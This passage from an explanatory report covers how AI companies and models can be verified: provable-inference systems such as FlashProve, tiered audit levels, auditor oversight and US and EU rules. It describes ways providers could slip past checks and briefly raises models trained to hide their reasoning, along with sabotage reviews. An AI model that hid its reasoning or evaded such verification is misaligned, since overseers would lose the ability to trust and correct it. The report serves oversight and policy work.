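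This could let evaluators check whether the version they tested is the one the company later sold, which they otherwise can't do. A regulator could also use it to check that a company serves only approved models.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main costs.

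| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Generating proofs | About 110 tokens (word fragments) a second on one H100 graphics processor |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| Extra computing | About 72 times the graphics-processor time of ordinary processing, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

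FlashProve is fast by the standards of the field. Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its measured rate, but it still requires far too much computation to use on every request.

A provider could prove only a random sample of its replies. If a proof takes 72 times the computing of a normal reply, proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to the total. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, 60 random checks would catch it with a probability of about 95%. The provider would have to commit to its replies before learning which ones it must prove, or it could behave honestly only for those. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, also look for an alternative that takes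 less computing than full proofs.

### What FlashProve leaves unproved

FlashProve proves a calculation in whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint on a competing system, cites Anthropic's finding that the whole-number version's top choice of token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, then at the 6.8% rate the two versions would produce the same 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 times.

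Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest provider would fail a test that required such a match unless it served the whole-number version. A looser test would accept its replies but give less assurance that they came from the committed model.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies the looser test. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations. It doesn't check the random sampling normally used to choose each word. Solberg notes that if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time needed to produce a proof might leak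 information about the weights.

The software could also contain errors. The researchers used a program that checks mathematical arguments to verify the protocol's security properties, but that verification doesn't cover the fast checking program or the program that generates the proofs. Ticong reports that Anthropic has not announced any plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

Other designs remove some of these limits but add new ones. Solberg's system covers whole replies, including the random choices made in generating them, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. But about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. Song's design checks random parts of the computation as the provider ran it, in floating-point arithmetic. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still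 pass.

### Questions that still need people

Even a perfect proof of which model wrote a reply wouldn't show whether the model is safe. It also wouldn't cover models the company uses internally and never has to prove anything about. The table pairs some questions an evaluator might ask with the evidence that could answer them.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the model I tested write this reply? | Provable inference |
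| Did this chip run the approved software? | Remote attestation by the chip |
| Has anyone changed this log since March? | A fingerprint of the log published in March |
| Did staff record every incident in the log? | Interviews and other internal records |
| Did training teach the model to hide its reasoning? | Training records, tests and conversations with the researchers |
| Why did managers accept this risk? | Internal messages and interviews |

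FlashProve could not have verified any of the answers that METR took on trust in its review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but an evaluator could have investigated them by reading OpenAI's records and questioning the people who trained and used the model.

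## Can a certificate for an AI company be built on direct access?

Very few people can read an AI company's training records or question its engineers. A hospital that buys an AI system, an insurer that covers it and a legislator who writes rules for it can't each send a team to the developer. Someone has to look on their behalf and report in a form they can use. Investors already rely in the same way on an auditor's signed opinion of accounts whose details they never see.

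Buyers who relied on the Ali Enterprises certificate had no way to know that the auditors had not gained access to parts of the factory. A certificate for an AI company could avoid this problem if it were based on direct access and stated how much access the evaluators had.

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for such a system. They argue that a shared audit would spare customers from investigating each developer themselves and give data for setting premiums to insurers, some of which now exclude harm from AI altogether. They also point out that an audit of a business that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

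### What the audit would cover

The auditor would check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and would compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover misuse (such as cyberattacks), behaviour the developer didn't intend, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

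Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known product while a riskier model runs inside the company.
- The company later relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the version she tested no longer exists.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps to cause harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps.
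- The company guards its public service well but leaves the computers that store its model weights exposed.

The audits at Rana Plaza had a similar fault, since they dealt with individual tenants and nobody assessed the building.

Besides the company's models, an auditor has to study how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. Hardware records are useful because a large training run needs a lot of computing power. If the company can't account for a large share of the computing power it used, it may have a model that it hasn't shown the auditor.

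### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how thorough an audit is. The AALs cover the whole audit, whereas Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 grade access to a model.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can and can't expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its reasoning text; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps in documents, but no intentional concealment |
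| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to models' internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use and release decisions; staff from several departments | Negligence, selective reporting and broken rules in the areas sampled, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internals; any process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but not tampering with the monitoring itself |
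| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but not wholly new ways of cheating |

An auditor can draw different conclusions at each level. At AAL-1, she might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, she might report that she repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, she could rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

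Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the best current practice reached AAL-1, and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at that level. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier companies and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain even with heavy investment. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic later in 2026 had some features of AAL-2, such as internal data and interviews, but METR studied a single question and did not test the unreleased models.

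The two lower levels mainly catch mistakes. A company that falsified its records could pass both, much as Ali Enterprises did. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a sceptic who believed the company would cheat whenever it could. AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic. It borrows from arms control verification because Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

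Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4. That level seems higher than necessary, because an auditor with access to incident logs, like METR at Anthropic, can already open those logs without warning.

The levels also describe what auditors do, but nobody has yet measured how much those auditors catch, so the detection rate d of an AAL-2 audit in the false-pass calculation is unknown. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, which would work somewhat like the backchecks in Gujarat. But two auditors who read the same false log would reach the same wrong conclusion.

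### Who would audit the auditors?

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those whose work is poor. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would approve its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with a very rich industry for experts.

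Such a body could itself become too close to the companies, so much of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove members, making it harder for any one government to take control.

Auditors under oversight would still have an interest in being hired again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company. At AAL-3, they would require auditors' pay to come from a source other than the company.

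Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any single client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only on frontier AI would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and there are few frontier AI companies. They therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of work.

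**Cost.** They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.2% of that revenue. The expense may be a bigger problem for auditors. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Even an auditor that takes no fee from a company can therefore depend on it for the resources to do the work.

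More funding can't quickly produce more people who understand both auditing and frontier models. If a law creates demand faster than competent auditors can meet it, companies will hire whoever is available. Brundage and colleagues propose graded qualifications, training for academics, and teams of specialists under a lead auditor who is responsible for the result. They also warn that auditors may refuse the riskiest systems, since a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn. They therefore propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, drafted so that at least one of the auditor and developer remains liable.

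**False confidence** is the objection with the most evidence from other industries. Accountants speak of an "expectations gap" because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise less. Assurance levels could narrow the gap for readers who understand them. But a company could advertise that it was "independently audited to AAL-1", and many customers would not know that AAL-1 is the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger that audits turn into box-ticking, and say that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would make almost everyone worse off.

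### What the rules require

A law can make an AI company publish documents, hire an outside auditor or give a public authority access. The table shows which of these the main rules and proposals require.

| Rule | Documents | Outside audit | Access for a public authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No, though a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators | Yes, to models | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
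| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, every year | No, only reports | Signed; audits begin in 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No, only reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mainly from auditors | Voluntary, by vetted auditors | No | Signed; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Emergency power over models | Bill before Congress |
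| White House accord | No legal duty | Voluntary | No | Signed in September 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws on frontier AI that requires an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor will check compliance with the Act and the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details that follow come from the bill's engrossed text, the version that one chamber passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

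The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict her notes. The bill doesn't mention interviews or tests of models, so an auditor who wants them would have to argue that the right to materials implies them. The bill protects whistleblowers who report to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among these recipients.

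The auditor mainly assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the bill, which includes following its own published framework for catastrophic risks. A company that sets lax limits in its framework could therefore pass, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy and explain its redactions. The state also gets the redacted copy. The bill doesn't give any agency the power to inspect the company.

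A first violation costs at most $1 million, less than one day's revenue for the smallest company covered, and later ones at most $3 million each. Under the deterrence condition, these penalties will matter little to a company that expects to gain more by breaking the rules. The risk of bad publicity may matter more, provided the damaging passages are not redacted. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. How far the law goes in that direction will depend on how auditors interpret "reasonably necessary".

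California regulates auditors without requiring AI developers to hire them. Under SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". It must also write procedures for suspending them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an auditor take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. A company might choose to be audited because, if someone later sues over harm from its AI, a court can consider the fact that it was audited, though the audit doesn't decide the case.

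AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the legislature weakened one safeguard before passing the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, much like the rule for senior bank examiners. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

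The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. Its representative argued that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would encourage audits of doubtful quality and create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses depend on. The Chamber was right about the missing standards, and a registration number could give a weak auditor undeserved credibility. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the state to develop criteria a year before the register is due. The agency expected an earlier version of the register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

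Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements. For now, California will vet auditors, but no one will be required to hire them. Illinois will require audits but won't license the auditors.

New York's RAISE Act relies on documents and incident reports from the companies themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the act requires no independent audit and adds that it does not protect whistleblowers.

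Only the EU's rules clearly allow a public authority to examine a model directly. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts, so the company doesn't choose the evaluators. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request must give reasons and a deadline, so the company has advance notice of the evaluation. Article 92 also concerns the model and gives no right to enter offices and question staff.

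The Code of Practice goes further on outside evaluation, but companies can decline to sign it, and those that sign choose their own evaluators. Signatories report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and security, and that New York's law and California's earlier transparency law only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour.

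The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and replace differing state rules with one national standard, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), its lead sponsor. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would also provide for licensed verifiers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. Under the Illinois bill, a company could satisfy the state by complying with a federal law that requires equivalent audits.

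The White House accord is voluntary. A company that breaks its promise to accept outside scrutiny may be embarrassed but doesn't face a fine.

### What a useful certificate would state

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to state its scope and exclusions, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Illinois will require some of this, along with the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and signature. But the bill doesn't require a list of what the company refused to show, the versions of the models examined or an expiry date. A reader needs all three to judge the result. The table shows what a short public certificate could contain for an invented company and its model, M4.

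| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Question and exclusions | Did the company follow its own safety rules when it released M4? The audit did not cover theft of the weights. |
| Conclusion | Yes, with one late test |
| Assurance level | AAL-2 |
| Model versions | M4 as released on 3 March, and the same model without filters |
| Dates | Work from 1 February to 30 April, using logs from 1 January |
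| Evidence | The auditor repeated 12 of the company's 40 tests. She has only the company's word on how it chose the training data. |
| Access refused | Messages between members of the release committee, on legal grounds |
| Redactions | Two paragraphs on training methods, one of which the auditor thinks could have been public |
| Choice and payment | An oversight body chose the auditor and paid her from a common fund |
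| Expiry | 31 October |
| Events that void it | Further training, a new tool, a weaker filter or a serious incident |

METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already contained several of these entries, such as a named model and a time limit on its conclusion.

Recording refused access on the certificate would also change the company's incentives, because a company loses nothing by withholding an embarrassing record if the certificate doesn't mention the refusal. Brundage and colleagues go further. They want auditors to be able to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can, and they want disputes to go to arbitration. The auditor would need to explain the refusal in enough detail for readers to tell a legal objection from an evasion.

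An expiry date protects readers only from slow changes, because a company can alter a model the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to warn auditors of important changes, and certificates to lapse or fall to a lower grade until someone has reviewed the changes. They suggest that the oversight body keep a public website with each company's auditor and latest results, because a customer with an old PDF would otherwise not know that the certificate had lapsed. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should count, so the auditor would have to name the events herself, specifically enough for an employee or a customer to recognise one.
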